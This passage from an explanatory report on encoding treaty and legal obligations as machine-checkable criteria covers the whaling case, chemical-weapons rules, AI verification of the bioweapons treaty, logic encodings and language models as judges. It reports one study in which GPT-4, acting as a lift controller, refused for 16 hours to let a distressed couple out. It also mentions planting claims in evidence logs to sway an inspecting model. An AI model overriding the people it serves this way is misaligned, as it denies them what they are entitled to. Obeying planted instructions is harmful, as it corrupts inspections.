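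The Court compared two things it could examine, the programme's stated aims g and its design and conduct d, instead of asking what Japan intended. An encoder can write this condition as reasonable(d, g). It is still a standard, but evidence can bear on it much more directly than on intent. The Court looked at seven kinds of evidence.

| What the Court examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| The decision to kill whales instead of studying live ones | Some data required dead whales, but Japan had done little to find out whether other methods would work |
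| The scale of the killing | The minke target was about twice that of the previous programme, although the two had much in common |
| How Japan chose its sample sizes | The fin and humpback samples were too small for the programme's own aims, and Japan did not explain the minke figure clearly |
| Targets compared with catches | The whalers took 103 minke whales in 2012–13, only 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and no humpbacks |
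| The time frame | The programme had no end date |
| Scientific output | Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers since 2005 |
| Cooperation with other researchers | There was little |

Japan blamed its small catches on activists who had obstructed its ships, but it took no humpbacks because it had agreed to spare them for diplomatic reasons. Its main ship also lacked the equipment to take large fin whales. Japan argued that it could still get useful results from fewer whales. The Court reasoned that if this was true, the targets were probably larger than the research required, and if it was false, the programme could not achieve its aims.

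A program could collect several of these facts, such as the catch figures and the end date, but combining them is harder. UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reported that the Court treated the time frame, the output and the lack of cooperation as additional grounds for doubt. A checklist that gave all seven kinds of evidence equal weight would therefore misrepresent the Court's reasoning. The Court published no weights and did not state how many failings would have been enough.

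The Court found by 12 votes to 4 that JARPA II fell outside the exemption. It accepted that the programme involved activities that could broadly count as research, but held that the evidence did not show its design and implementation to be reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had therefore broken three of the convention's rules on commercial whaling, and the Court ordered it to revoke the permits.

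The four dissenting judges objected to both the method and the result. Hisashi Owada would have presumed that Japan was acting in good faith and left the quality of its science to the whaling commission's Scientific Committee. Ronny Abraham thought the majority had resolved doubts about the programme against Japan. Mohamed Bennouna and Abdulqawi Yusuf argued that flaws in a research programme do not turn it into commercial whaling. This last objection is strong if the question is what Japan was actually doing. But the majority asked only whether Japan qualified for an exemption, and a badly designed programme may fail to qualify even if nobody intended it to disguise commercial whaling.

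As Payne (2014) pointed out at the time in *Australia v. Japan*, the ruling did not prohibit all future whaling under the convention. In 2015 Japan started a new Antarctic programme that addressed the Court's criticisms almost one by one. It covered a single species, reduced the target to 333 minke whales a year, set a period of 12 years and included more work on non-lethal methods. Experts advising the whaling commission said Japan had not shown that it needed to kill whales for this research, but Japan went ahead. It left the convention in 2019 and stopped whaling in the Antarctic. The new programme may have been better science, or Japan may have learned which features a court would look at. The Court's seven kinds of evidence would not easily distinguish these explanations, and any inspector that publishes its indicators will face the same difficulty.

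### A purpose question settled by a vote

In October 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by filling it with an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl. The drugs subdued the hostage-takers, but more than 120 hostages died. Police cannot control how much of an airborne drug each person breathes in, so a dose that puts one person to sleep may kill another. The CWC permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and its members disagreed for years afterwards about whether this covered such operations.

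On 1 December 2021 the members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt an understanding that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia was among those that voted against it.

The decision makes the rule much easier to encode. A program no longer has to check whether police had a proper purpose for releasing such a chemical, only whether the chemical acts on the central nervous system and whether they released it as an aerosol. But the decision does not list the chemicals it covers or settle whether police may deliver the same drug by dart.

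Abstentions do not count, so the decision passed with 89 per cent in favour, well above the two-thirds the treaty requires for matters of substance when members cannot reach consensus. It is less clear whether the decision counts as an agreed interpretation under the Vienna Convention, which requires agreement between the parties. In the whaling case, the Court refused to treat the commission's resolutions as a later agreement on interpretation when members had adopted them without Japan's support. A program that returned "violation" for a Russian police operation would apply an interpretation that Russia had voted against.

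### What a flag is worth

One option for an encoder who cannot rely on such a decision is to judge purpose from observable indicators, as the Court did. Their weakness is clearest when an inspector uses them to screen many sites.

Suppose there are 100,000 sites, and 1 in 1,000 is in breach. The indicator is a purchase of far more growth medium than a site's declared work needs. It appears at 80 per cent of the sites in breach and 5 per cent of the lawful ones. The inspector will flag 80 of the 100 sites in breach, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 lawful ones. The chance that a flagged site is in breach is

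80 / (80 + 4,995) ≈ 1.6%.

More than 98 per cent of the flags are false alarms, even though the indicator is 16 times as common at sites in breach as at lawful sites. To make half the flags correct, the inspector would need an indicator that appears at only about 1 in 1,250 lawful sites.

The judges in the whaling case did not have this problem, because Australia had already chosen one programme and gathered evidence about it for years. If the chance of a breach is one in two before anyone checks the indicator, the same flag raises it to 94 per cent, so evidence that is useful to a court can be nearly useless for screening.

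Combining indicators helps if they are independent. A site that shows two indicators as good as this one has a 20 per cent chance of being in breach, and a site that shows three has an 80 per cent chance. But only about half the sites in breach would show all three, and real indicators are rarely independent. A growing vaccine company may buy large fermenters, order a lot of growth medium and keep its work secret from competitors, all for the same lawful reason.

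The figures also hold only if nobody reacts to the test. If cheats learn the indicator and bring their rate down to 5 per cent, a flag provides no information. Honest operators will adapt too, perhaps by giving up useful research that looks suspicious. A criterion that returned "violation" for every flag would in effect forbid looking suspicious, which Article I does not do, so the criterion should normally return "undetermined" for a flag.

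### Making the owner justify it, or asking people

The inspector could instead ask the operators of flagged sites to explain their activities. The wording of Article I supports this, since it bans what has "no justification". The CWC goes further when one member demands a short-notice inspection of another, requiring the inspected state to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate that it is complying. No member has yet used this procedure.

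In the example, suppose that 98 per cent of flagged lawful sites can give a satisfactory explanation, and that half of the flagged sites in breach can invent one. That leaves about 100 lawful sites and 40 in breach without a good explanation, so the chance that such a site is in breach rises to 29 per cent. However, 60 of the 100 sites in breach escape detection, 20 because they were never flagged and 40 because their invented explanations were accepted.

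A burden of justification requires the state to have a good purpose and to keep records that prove it. A lawful laboratory can fail if its records are poor or if proving its purpose would reveal a trade secret. In 1995, Iraq's failure to explain its growth medium helped expose a real weapons programme. But by 2003 Iraq could not document the destruction of all its old anthrax, and the American and British governments treated the gap as a sign of hidden stocks, which investigators did not find after the invasion.

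Referring the case to people changes the wording of the obligation least, because they can consider facts that no encoder thought to list, but it changes who controls the meaning. The 16 judges in the whaling case split 12 to 4 on the same evidence and the same treaty, so a different panel might have reached a different result. Referral therefore gives up the consistency that makes a machine-checkable criterion attractive. States would also fight over seats on the panel, much as Russia fought over the discretion of nuclear inspectors.

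Parties can use these methods in sequence. Indicators would reduce 100,000 sites to about 5,000, and explanations would reduce those to 140, few enough for a panel to examine. Only the panel would return "violation". This looks like the most defensible arrangement for a purpose test, if the parties accept how many breaches it will miss.

### The American proposal for an AI verifier

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the treaty has never had a verification system and the United States had rejected a draft one in 2001, after seven years of negotiations. The Kremlin's spokesman called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested writing it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft's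 *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*

Specialists liked the political signal more than the technical idea. NTI, an American organisation working to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the proposal and recommended using AI to find signs of illicit activity. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, wrote that an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme, and that no expert expected AI to solve this by itself. He urged governments to use Trump's interest to strengthen the treaty in other ways, such as by helping poorer countries with AI tools. CBW Events asked whether a shared system might leak classified information from its training data, and whether states would trust results that nobody could explain.

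The most detailed plan came from Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* It proposed a one-year voluntary trial in which AI would compare states' annual reports with public information such as patents, budgets and scientific papers. The system might flag a sudden rise in purchases, or a laboratory that abruptly stopped publishing. A human analyst would review each flag, and the state would receive the reasoning and have time to reply in writing before any formal consultation. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, likewise concluded that AI could assist analysts but not replace human judgement in compliance decisions.

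The Georgetown article also identified a serious bias. A system that relied on public data would mostly examine states that had chosen to be open. In 2025, 74 of the 113 states that submitted annual reports restricted access to theirs. The false alarm rate in the earlier example would therefore differ between countries. A laboratory can only appear to stop publishing if it had published before, so the system would flag secretive states less often, whatever they were doing.

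Little came of the proposal in its first year. The United States submitted no working paper on it to the treaty's December 2025 meetings and instead held a lunchtime event, which The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes unflatteringly. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, listed possible uses of AI, including helping states fill in their reports, flagging problematic research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but when he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he did not connect it to AI. These uses could all be worthwhile, but none of them required the United States to say what evidence would show a forbidden purpose.

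*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, March 2026) found that ideas for detecting weapons programmes with AI remained "largely untested", and that nobody had yet used AI tools even for the treaty's routine reporting. The White House biosecurity team had meanwhile shrunk from about 30 people under President Biden to a handful, according to a Washington Post article that UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026) summarised in August. A year and a day after Trump's speech, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons.

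The treaty's members have kept negotiating without the AI system. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports on their August meeting, does not mention it. At that meeting, American delegates raised questions about whether any verification arrangements should be legally binding. The members agreed on most of a text about what future verification talks would cover, using language from Article I as a compromise. They plan to finish their report at a final session on 7–11 December 2026. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of it in recent sessions.

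The delegates also argued over whether a passage on trade and cooperation should refer to "purposes not prohibited" or to "peaceful uses". Anyone encoding the passage would need to know which they chose, because the purposes not prohibited under the Chemical Weapons Convention include law enforcement and some military uses, which few people would call peaceful.

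## Writing the rule in code or formal logic

Once the parties have settled what a clause means, someone has to encode it, which means writing it in a form that a computer can run. Programmers and lawyers have been encoding real laws for about 40 years, and their work shows how many decisions the laws' drafters left to them.

### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In the early 1980s, six computer scientists translated much of Britain's new citizenship law into Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) explains how they did it. Their version of section 1(1), which covers people born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, runs roughly as follows:

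```
x acquires British citizenship on date y
   if x was born in the UK on date y
   and y is on or after 1 January 1983
   and x has a parent who, on date y,
       was a British citizen or settled in the UK
```

The program works backwards from the conclusion. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, it checks where and when he was born, who his father is, and what his father's status was at the time. It replaces each condition that the Act defines with its definition, until only conditions that the Act leaves undefined remain.

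Most of these were plain facts, such as a date of birth, but the Act also used phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The team didn't try to define them. The program returned the answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, which leaves "good character" as an open predicate for a person to decide. This is more useful than "undetermined" because it shows which question remains.

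An open predicate doesn't always need an answer. Suppose a criterion returns "violation" only when p and q are both true, and a machine can measure p but only a panel can decide q. If p is false, the result is "no violation" regardless of q, so the panel has to decide q only when p is true.

Negation caused more trouble. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it, a convention known as negation as failure. When both parents are unknown, the program can't prove that either qualified. It would conclude that neither did, treat this as showing the contrary, and deny the child citizenship, the opposite of the Act's purpose. The team had the program ask its user whether the parents had failed to qualify, but only after someone had identified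 both.

Suppose a treaty allows a risky experiment only after a safety review, and an automated inspector finds no review on file. Under negation as failure, the inspector treats the missing record as proof that no review took place. The parties may want this, since it gives operators a reason to keep good records. But it also puts the burden of proof on operators, and a programmer who writes "not" in the code can adopt that rule without noticing.

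The team also had to fill gaps in the Act. For example, the Act did not specify when an abandoned child becomes a citizen. Its wording implied the day of birth, but the team used the day of discovery because nobody would know the exact date of birth. The Act also made no provision for parents who are found later and do not qualify. Under the program's rules, the child would then lose citizenship, a possibility the drafters do not seem to have considered.

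### Rules as code

Governments have since taken up this kind of work under the name "rules as code". Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, describe two forms. Ex post encoding converts an existing law into code, as the nationality project did. In co-drafting, drafters write the legal text and the code together.

Co-drafting a treaty lets the negotiators add a sentence while they are still negotiating if the code reveals a case that the text does not cover. An encoder who finds the same gap after signature has to guess, leave it open or ask for an amendment. But co-drafting may also force the parties to discuss questions they had agreed to avoid, such as how much territory Resolution 242 required Israel to leave.

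In July 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a consultation on a more official version that it calls law as code. Each public authority and software vendor now translates the same law separately, which duplicates work and produces inconsistent results. Under law as code, a state would publish one authorised, executable version for everyone to use. The legal text would still be binding, and the parts that need discretion or evaluation would "remain visible as such".

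Keeping those parts visible means leaving open predicates open, which is a good principle. The OECD also says that law as code does not affect how the law is interpreted, which is harder to believe. If every agency runs the same official code, the interpretation built into it will decide nearly every case, and the legal text will matter mainly when someone challenges a result.

Some programming languages are designed for encoding legal rules. Catala, developed by French researchers, follows the usual structure of statutes, in which a general rule comes first and exceptions follow. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains that a Catala program uses an exception if exactly one applies and reports a conflict if two or more do. If neither an exception nor the general rule applies, it reports a gap. Encoding the French family benefits rules in Catala helped reveal an error in the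 government's software, which departed from the legislators' intentions on some fine distinctions.

### One rule in three forms

A short invented treaty rule shows how much an encoder has to decide:

> A party must notify the other before starting a large training run, except in an emergency.

In if-then form, it might become:

```
IF   a party starts a training run
AND  the run will use more than 10^26 operations
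AND  there is no emergency
AND  the party has not notified the other party
THEN violation
```

The same rule can be written in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, written [O], and permissions, written [P]. "Defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a weaker one.

```
r1:  largeRun             =>  [O] notifyFirst
r2:  largeRun, emergency  =>  [P] not notifyFirst
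r2 > r1
```

Rule r1 requires a party to give notice before any large run. Rule r2 permits a party to skip the notice in an emergency. The last line makes r2 the stronger rule. Without it, the two rules would conflict in an emergency and no conclusion would follow.

The two encodings can treat an unproven emergency differently. Read literally, the if-then version produces a violation only if the inspector can establish that there was no emergency. In the logic version, r2 has no effect until someone establishes an emergency, so the burden of proof falls on the party that skipped the notice. The original sentence does not assign the burden to either side.

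| Wording | What the encodings do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "A party" | Repeat the term or omit it | Whether a private company's run counts |
| "must" | Treat any missed notice as a breach | Whether a prompt late notice repairs it |
| "notify" | Use an undefined label | Whether sending a notice is enough, or the other side must receive it |
| "before" | Accept notice one second before the start | Whether the other side needs time to respond |
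| "large" | Use 10^26 operations, or an undefined label | Which measure and which limit to use |
| "training run" | Count each run separately | Whether related runs count together |
| "except" | Remove the duty altogether | Whether the party must notify once the emergency is over |
| "emergency" | Place the burden of proof on one side or the other | Who decides, and what counts |

That makes eight choices for a 16-word sentence. Defeasible deontic logic can express some of the alternatives, but the encoder has to think of them first. For instance, an encoder can attach a second duty, such as reporting within a day, that takes effect if a party breaks the first one, and fulfilling it makes up for the breach.

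### Three people encode the same Act

Witt and colleagues tested how far different people make the same choices when encoding legislation. They were concerned about errors like those in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act in Turnip, a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic. The assistants had already worked together on a larger encoding project, so they shared some habits.

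In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, including those for research or study and for parody or satire. In the second week they first met for two hours to agree on a list of terms, then separately encoded other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. Each person had up to seven and a half hours a week.

The researchers measured the similarity of two encodings A and B as the number of items they share, divided by the average number of items in each:

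similarity = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

They calculated this separately for terms, such as "is a computer program", and for whole rules. They then standardised names and tenses in the encodings, corrected faulty structures, and measured again. The table gives the average over the three pairs of participants.

| | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
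| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

Agreeing on a vocabulary probably helped a great deal, although the sample was only three people and the sections differed from week to week. The low figures for rules make the disagreement look greater than it was, because the measure compares code rather than results. If one person writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another writes it as two, the measure counts the encodings as different even though they always give the same answer.

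Some of the remaining differences did affect meaning. One participant treated "research or study" as a single term, while another split it into several. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the second version was probably closer to the law. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two participants encoded a duty to consider them, but the third did not, so that version omitted the obligation expressed by "shall". Only one participant's published rule includes the fifth matter, how much of the work someone copied, though the others may have put it in a separate rule.

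Tidying the code does not resolve such differences, and Witt and colleagues warn that it can accidentally change a rule's meaning. They therefore recommend a separate legal check, in which lawyers read the text in context, consider its purpose, return to the wording and test the code against decided cases. This check is similar to the method of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Phrases like "sufficient acknowledgement" still depend on the facts of each case. The participants marked many vague terms with an asterisk to show that a person had to interpret them.

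The legal check cannot make an encoding authoritative either. In Australia, only the courts can settle what a statute means, and they do not give advice before a dispute. Treaty parties are better placed because, if they agree on a meaning, they can settle it themselves and record it.

### Road and sea treaties in temporal logic

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the 1972 convention on preventing collisions at sea come closest to having machine-checkable criteria, mainly because engineers want self-driving cars and ships to obey them. Engineers often encode such rules in temporal logic, which has operators for time. G means "always", F means "at some point" and U means "until". A subscript sets a time limit, so F with the subscript [0, 60] means "at some point within 60 seconds".

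Programmers usually work from national law, not directly from the road convention. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) explains that each country has to turn the convention into national law, which Germany did through a road traffic act and then a more detailed regulation. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) starts from that regulation, whose rules it calls "often fuzzy", and puts rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic. Such an encoding captures one country's version of the treaty, so two countries that each encoded their own could end up with different tests for the same obligation.

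The duty to keep a safe distance comes from the convention itself. A driver must stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid hitting it if it suddenly slows or stops. According to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), one earlier team replaced this duty with an algebraic equation. The simplest equation of this kind is

d = vt + v²/(2a) − w²/(2b),

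where v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a and b are how hard each can brake, and t is the rear driver's reaction time. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and brake equally well, the last two terms cancel. The required distance is then 28 metres for a reaction time of one second and 56 metres for two. If the rear car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared while the front car manages 8, a one-second reaction requires 44 metres.

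"Sufficient distance" becomes a formula that still needs values for the driver's reaction time, t, and the braking performance. A computer that reacts in half a second could lawfully follow at 14 metres under this formula, but a human driver at that distance would be in breach. The convention has one standard for all drivers, so whoever sets t has to decide whether this difference is acceptable.

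At sea, rules that were written as instructions for experienced crews are becoming technical requirements for automated ships, as Austel, Wetzig and Westphal (2026), in *Formal specification of COLREG steering and sailing rules*, observe. Krasowski and Althoff (2021), in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, encoded the rules for two motor-driven ships that meet on the open sea in good visibility. If the ships meet head-on, each must turn to starboard (right). The encoding of this rule is

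G((¬H ∧ G[Δt, r] H) ⇒ (F[0, r+m] T ∧ F[r, r+2m] ¬H)),

where H means that the ships are in a head-on encounter, T is a clear turn to starboard, Δt is one time step, r is a reaction time and m is the time allowed for the manoeuvre. In words, if a head-on encounter begins and lasts for the whole reaction time, the ship must have made its turn by time r + m, and the encounter must be over by r + 2m.

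Under the treaty, a ship should act in "ample time", and a ship giving way should take "early and substantial action". The encoding represents "early" with r and m, and "substantial" with a minimum angle of turn. All three are adjustable settings whose values the treaty does not specify. Two ships approaching each other at 15 knots each close the gap by half a nautical mile a minute, so each extra minute in r or m lets them come half a nautical mile closer before the program reports a violation.

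The treaty describes a head-on encounter as one between ships on opposite or nearly opposite courses, but gives no angle. Researchers usually set the limit at 5 or 10 degrees, according to Krasowski and Althoff, and *Staying on Spec* (2026) uses 10. The choice can reverse a ship's duty. Suppose a ship making 6 knots sees another, making 20 knots, 7 degrees to its left, and they are on course to collide. Their courses are about 9 degrees from exactly opposite. A 10-degree limit makes the encounter head-on, so the slower ship must turn, while a 5-degree limit makes it a crossing in which the slower ship must hold its course. If the slower ship holds its course, a program using the 10-degree limit reports a violation and one using the 5-degree limit does not.

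The published definitions also leave a gap between head-on and crossing encounters. Suppose two ships of equal speed are on course to collide, and each is 6 degrees off the other's bow. Their courses are then 12 degrees from opposite. With the limit at 10 degrees, the courses are too far from opposite for the encounter to count as head-on, but each ship is too nearly in front of the other for it to count as a crossing. Only a general rule about keeping a safe distance still applies. The treaty avoids this problem by requiring a crew in any doubt to treat the encounter as head-on, but the encoding has no equivalent rule.

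The encoding captures the duty to keep a "safe speed" least well. It accepts any speed from zero to the ship's usual maximum, on the assumption that there is little traffic on the open sea, so a ship can hardly break the rule. The team's follow-up, *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), drops the rule because the ship's own limits guarantee compliance. It also ranks the duty to hold course below the other rules, so that duty is overridden if the other ship's movements create a duty to turn.

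Many other programs fill gaps in the treaty by drawing a zone around each obstacle that the ship must not enter. The regulations do not define such zones, and designers draw them differently, as *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020) points out.

Krasowski and Althoff ran their rules on the recorded tracks of more than 1,200 vessels in three areas off the US coast. Such data can reveal bad settings. If competent crews often break an encoded rule, the encoding may be wrong. But a high violation count could come from either careless crews or strict settings, since a shorter m turns more of the same voyages into violations. Adjusting the settings until most crews pass would make common practice define the duty, including any bad habits.

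### Language models as translators

Encoding rules by hand is slow. An experienced coder manages perhaps four or five pages a day, according to anecdotal figures that Horner, Mateis and colleagues report in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (2025). They tested eight language models on 22 short passages on complaint handling from an Australian telecommunications code and compared the results with an expert encoding of 52 rules.

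One of the best results came from GPT-4o after extra training on other parts of the code. It wrote 45 rules, 36 of which (80 per cent) fully matched an expert rule, and it found 69 per cent of the experts' rules. In this comparison, the models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions. More often they included too many or too few conditions, and they sometimes wrote "and" where the text meant "or". They also handled cross-references badly. A model might invent a term for "complied with clause (c)" and then not use it when encoding clause (c), so the two rules would not connect.

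The comparison also exposed a mistake by the experts. One clause requires a phone company to explain its procedures to customers who dislike its time limits and to those who want their complaint treated as urgent. The expert encoding covered only the first group, so some models lost marks for covering both. Horner and colleagues accept that every encoding is an interpretation, so a score against an expert's version partly measures whether the model's interpretation matches the expert's.

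*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on translating 20 German traffic rules into Prolog. The rules came from court decisions about what a solid white line on the road means. A simple prompt with worked examples produced 12 correct translations, and the same prompt with the rules reworded in simplified English produced 11. The team's own prompt, which made the model identify who must do what and describe the road scene before writing any code, produced 15. With only 20 rules, a lead of three is at most weak evidence that this prompt works better.

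Zin and colleagues report three typical kinds of error.

- **Timing.** Given a rule like "stop until the light turns green", the model tended to write a fixed prohibition, because Prolog has no built-in way to express "until".
- **Priority.** It caught many exceptions that began with "unless", but did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules should win.
- **Vague terms.** It wrote conditions such as `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without giving a distance.

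An encoded rule can leave "safe distance" undefined, as an open predicate, if someone is responsible for deciding when it holds. If nobody is, a program that uses negation as failure may conclude that no car is keeping a safe distance because it cannot prove that any car is.

Newer models would probably score higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Errors that are hard to notice are more worrying. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) re-examined a January 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 translated four statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule, which he had not noticed at the time. One statement required satellites to stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so it would compute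 a distance of zero for a satellite 400 km directly above the station.

Heydari and Leowald propose a second program that checks each encoding and sends faulty ones back to the model. The checker can find contradictions, missing cases and operations on the wrong kind of data. In a test they cite, GPT-4.1 wrote Catala code for French tax law that was grammatically valid 88.8 per cent of the time. The checker can guarantee only that results follow from the encoded rules. A program that measures distance along the ground can be as consistent as one that measures it through space, so someone who knows what the parties meant still has to choose between them.

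### Whether encoding exposes ambiguity or hides it

Sergot and colleagues argued that translating a law into logic helps people find and remove unintended ambiguity, even if nobody runs the program. The missing provision for an abandoned child's parents and the error in the French benefits software both support this claim. A programmer has to write something for every condition, and often finds that the legal text doesn't specify what.

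They also found fewer imprecise passages than they expected, and they could usually work out the intended meaning of imprecise or ambiguous passages with little difficulty. The Act may have been well drafted, but a reader who sees only one of two possible meanings would also have little difficulty. In the copyright experiment, someone working alone could easily have encoded "research or study" as one term without noticing that there was a choice, which became visible only when the researchers compared their encodings.

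People who rely on the finished code are less able to tell what it checks than the person who wrote it. A diplomat told that a program checks "safe speed" would not guess that hardly any ship can fail. Notation can also hide errors. Krasowski and Althoff explain in words that a collision is possible if the ships could meet within a set time, but the inequality in their printed formula is reversed, so it picks out ships that could not meet within that time. This is probably a misprint, but an experienced captain who does not read formulas could not spot it.

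Encoding therefore exposes ambiguity mainly to the encoder, and only if the encoder hesitates over a choice. To show the parties the ambiguity, the encoder has to record each choice and its alternatives, as in the table for the notification rule. Each party can also have its own team encode the clause separately. If the two programs give different results for a case, the parties have found something to negotiate. Matching results are weaker evidence that the clause is clear, because both teams may have made the same assumption. That is especially likely if both started from a draft by the same language model, so each team should finish its own version before looking at a model's draft.

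## Letting a language model apply the text

An encoder can give a language model a clause like "adequate human supervision", along with the evidence, and ask whether the clause was violated, instead of writing code to test it. The model will answer within seconds, even when the clause uses terms that no ordinary program could test. But the answer depends on how the model interprets those terms, and the parties may not know which interpretation it used.

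In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues told GPT-4 that it operated a lift and had to obey the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 kept the doors shut, and it still refused to let them out after 16 hours, when one of them was crying. Asimov's law does not rank harms, so GPT-4 supplied its own ranking. It accepted that confinement was a kind of harm but treated infection as worse.

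### What goes into a verdict

A request to a model usually contains:

- instructions that describe the task
- the rule
- guidance on reading the rule, such as definitions or worked examples
- the evidence
- the answers that the model may give

The model splits this text into tokens and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. If the answer must be yes or no, the software can take whichever is more probable. A reasoning model first writes out its working, then predicts the answer from both the original text and that working.

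In the first section's notation, the criterion becomes

c(e) = f(θ, i, r, g, e),

where e is the evidence, r the rule, g the guidance, i the instructions (including the allowed answers) and θ the values that the model acquired in training. The parties to a treaty negotiate r. Changing θ, i or g can produce a different criterion without touching the treaty, so a government that has accepted only the text has not yet accepted a criterion.

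Training a model to follow instructions can greatly change how it applies a text. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested several pairs of models on 138 insurance disputes. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version further trained to follow instructions. The further training was meant to make the models more useful in general, not to change how they read insurance policies. Yet the base version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters answered that the customer was covered in 80 disputes, and the further-trained version in none. For Google's Gemma, the number rose from 39 to 131.

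Instructions that look procedural can contain legal decisions. *Which Changes Matter?*, a 2026 paper, tests OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on legal cases. One of its prompts tells the model to identify the legal question, find provisions that might apply, match the facts to each element of those provisions, and compare similar alternatives. In the last step, the model must drop any provision whose elements the facts do not establish. In an inspection, that instruction would put the burden of proof on the accuser. Omitting it might put the burden on the operator, much like the effect of negation as failure in the nationality program.

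The prompt also tells the model to separate the facts of a case from any instructions planted in it. A model used for inspections would need this protection too, since most of its evidence comes from the inspected party. For example, an operator could write "an authorised reviewer has confirmed compliance" in a log, and the model would have to treat that as a claim to check.

Worked examples in the prompt can influence a model much as precedents do. Purushothama and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an OpenAI model overestimated how much people agreed about insurance terms, and that including a few examples in the prompt reduced the error. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on the examples, which may be as hard as agreeing on a definition.

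The people who judged the insurance disputes could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose yes or no. He et al. also made their models choose, but asked for a confidence score as well. A treaty inspector with only those two options could never answer "undetermined".

### Classifiers that read a policy

Companies that moderate online content already use language models in roughly this way. Older moderation classifiers instead learn from thousands of posts that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. They don't use the written policy, so when it changes, people have to relabel posts and engineers have to retrain the classifier.

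In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that read a policy at the time of use. A moderator supplies the policy and a post, and the model returns a classification with its reasoning. Because anyone can download the models, two rival states could each run an identical copy. If they amended their treaty, an inspector could use the model to apply the new wording the same day.

OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. One likely reason is that the labels record what people decided in borderline cases. A written policy may give little guidance on those cases, so a model applying it relies on its training. Parties who want to control the meaning of their agreement could find a set of cases they have labelled together as useful as a carefully drafted policy.

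### Five models and 56 rules

He et al. measured how often models reach different results when they apply the same rule to the same facts. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of principles for training its model Claude. The original rules described how a model should choose between two responses, for example by picking the one that most encourages freedom and equality. The researchers rewrote each rule as a command, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood."

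The test scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. The team kept about 166,000 English conversations of moderate length and drew 5,000 at random. Five open models acted as judges: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. Each judge received a rule, a user's request and a chatbot's response, and labeled the response as compliant or not. The judges always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling did not cause the disagreements.

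The measure of disagreement was Shannon entropy. If a share p of the judges say yes, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Five judges who all agree have an entropy of 0. A split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for an even split.

The team ran all 56 rules on 1,000 of the scenarios. For 20 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For two rules, this happened in over 85 per cent of them. One of these rules required a response to recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and the other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

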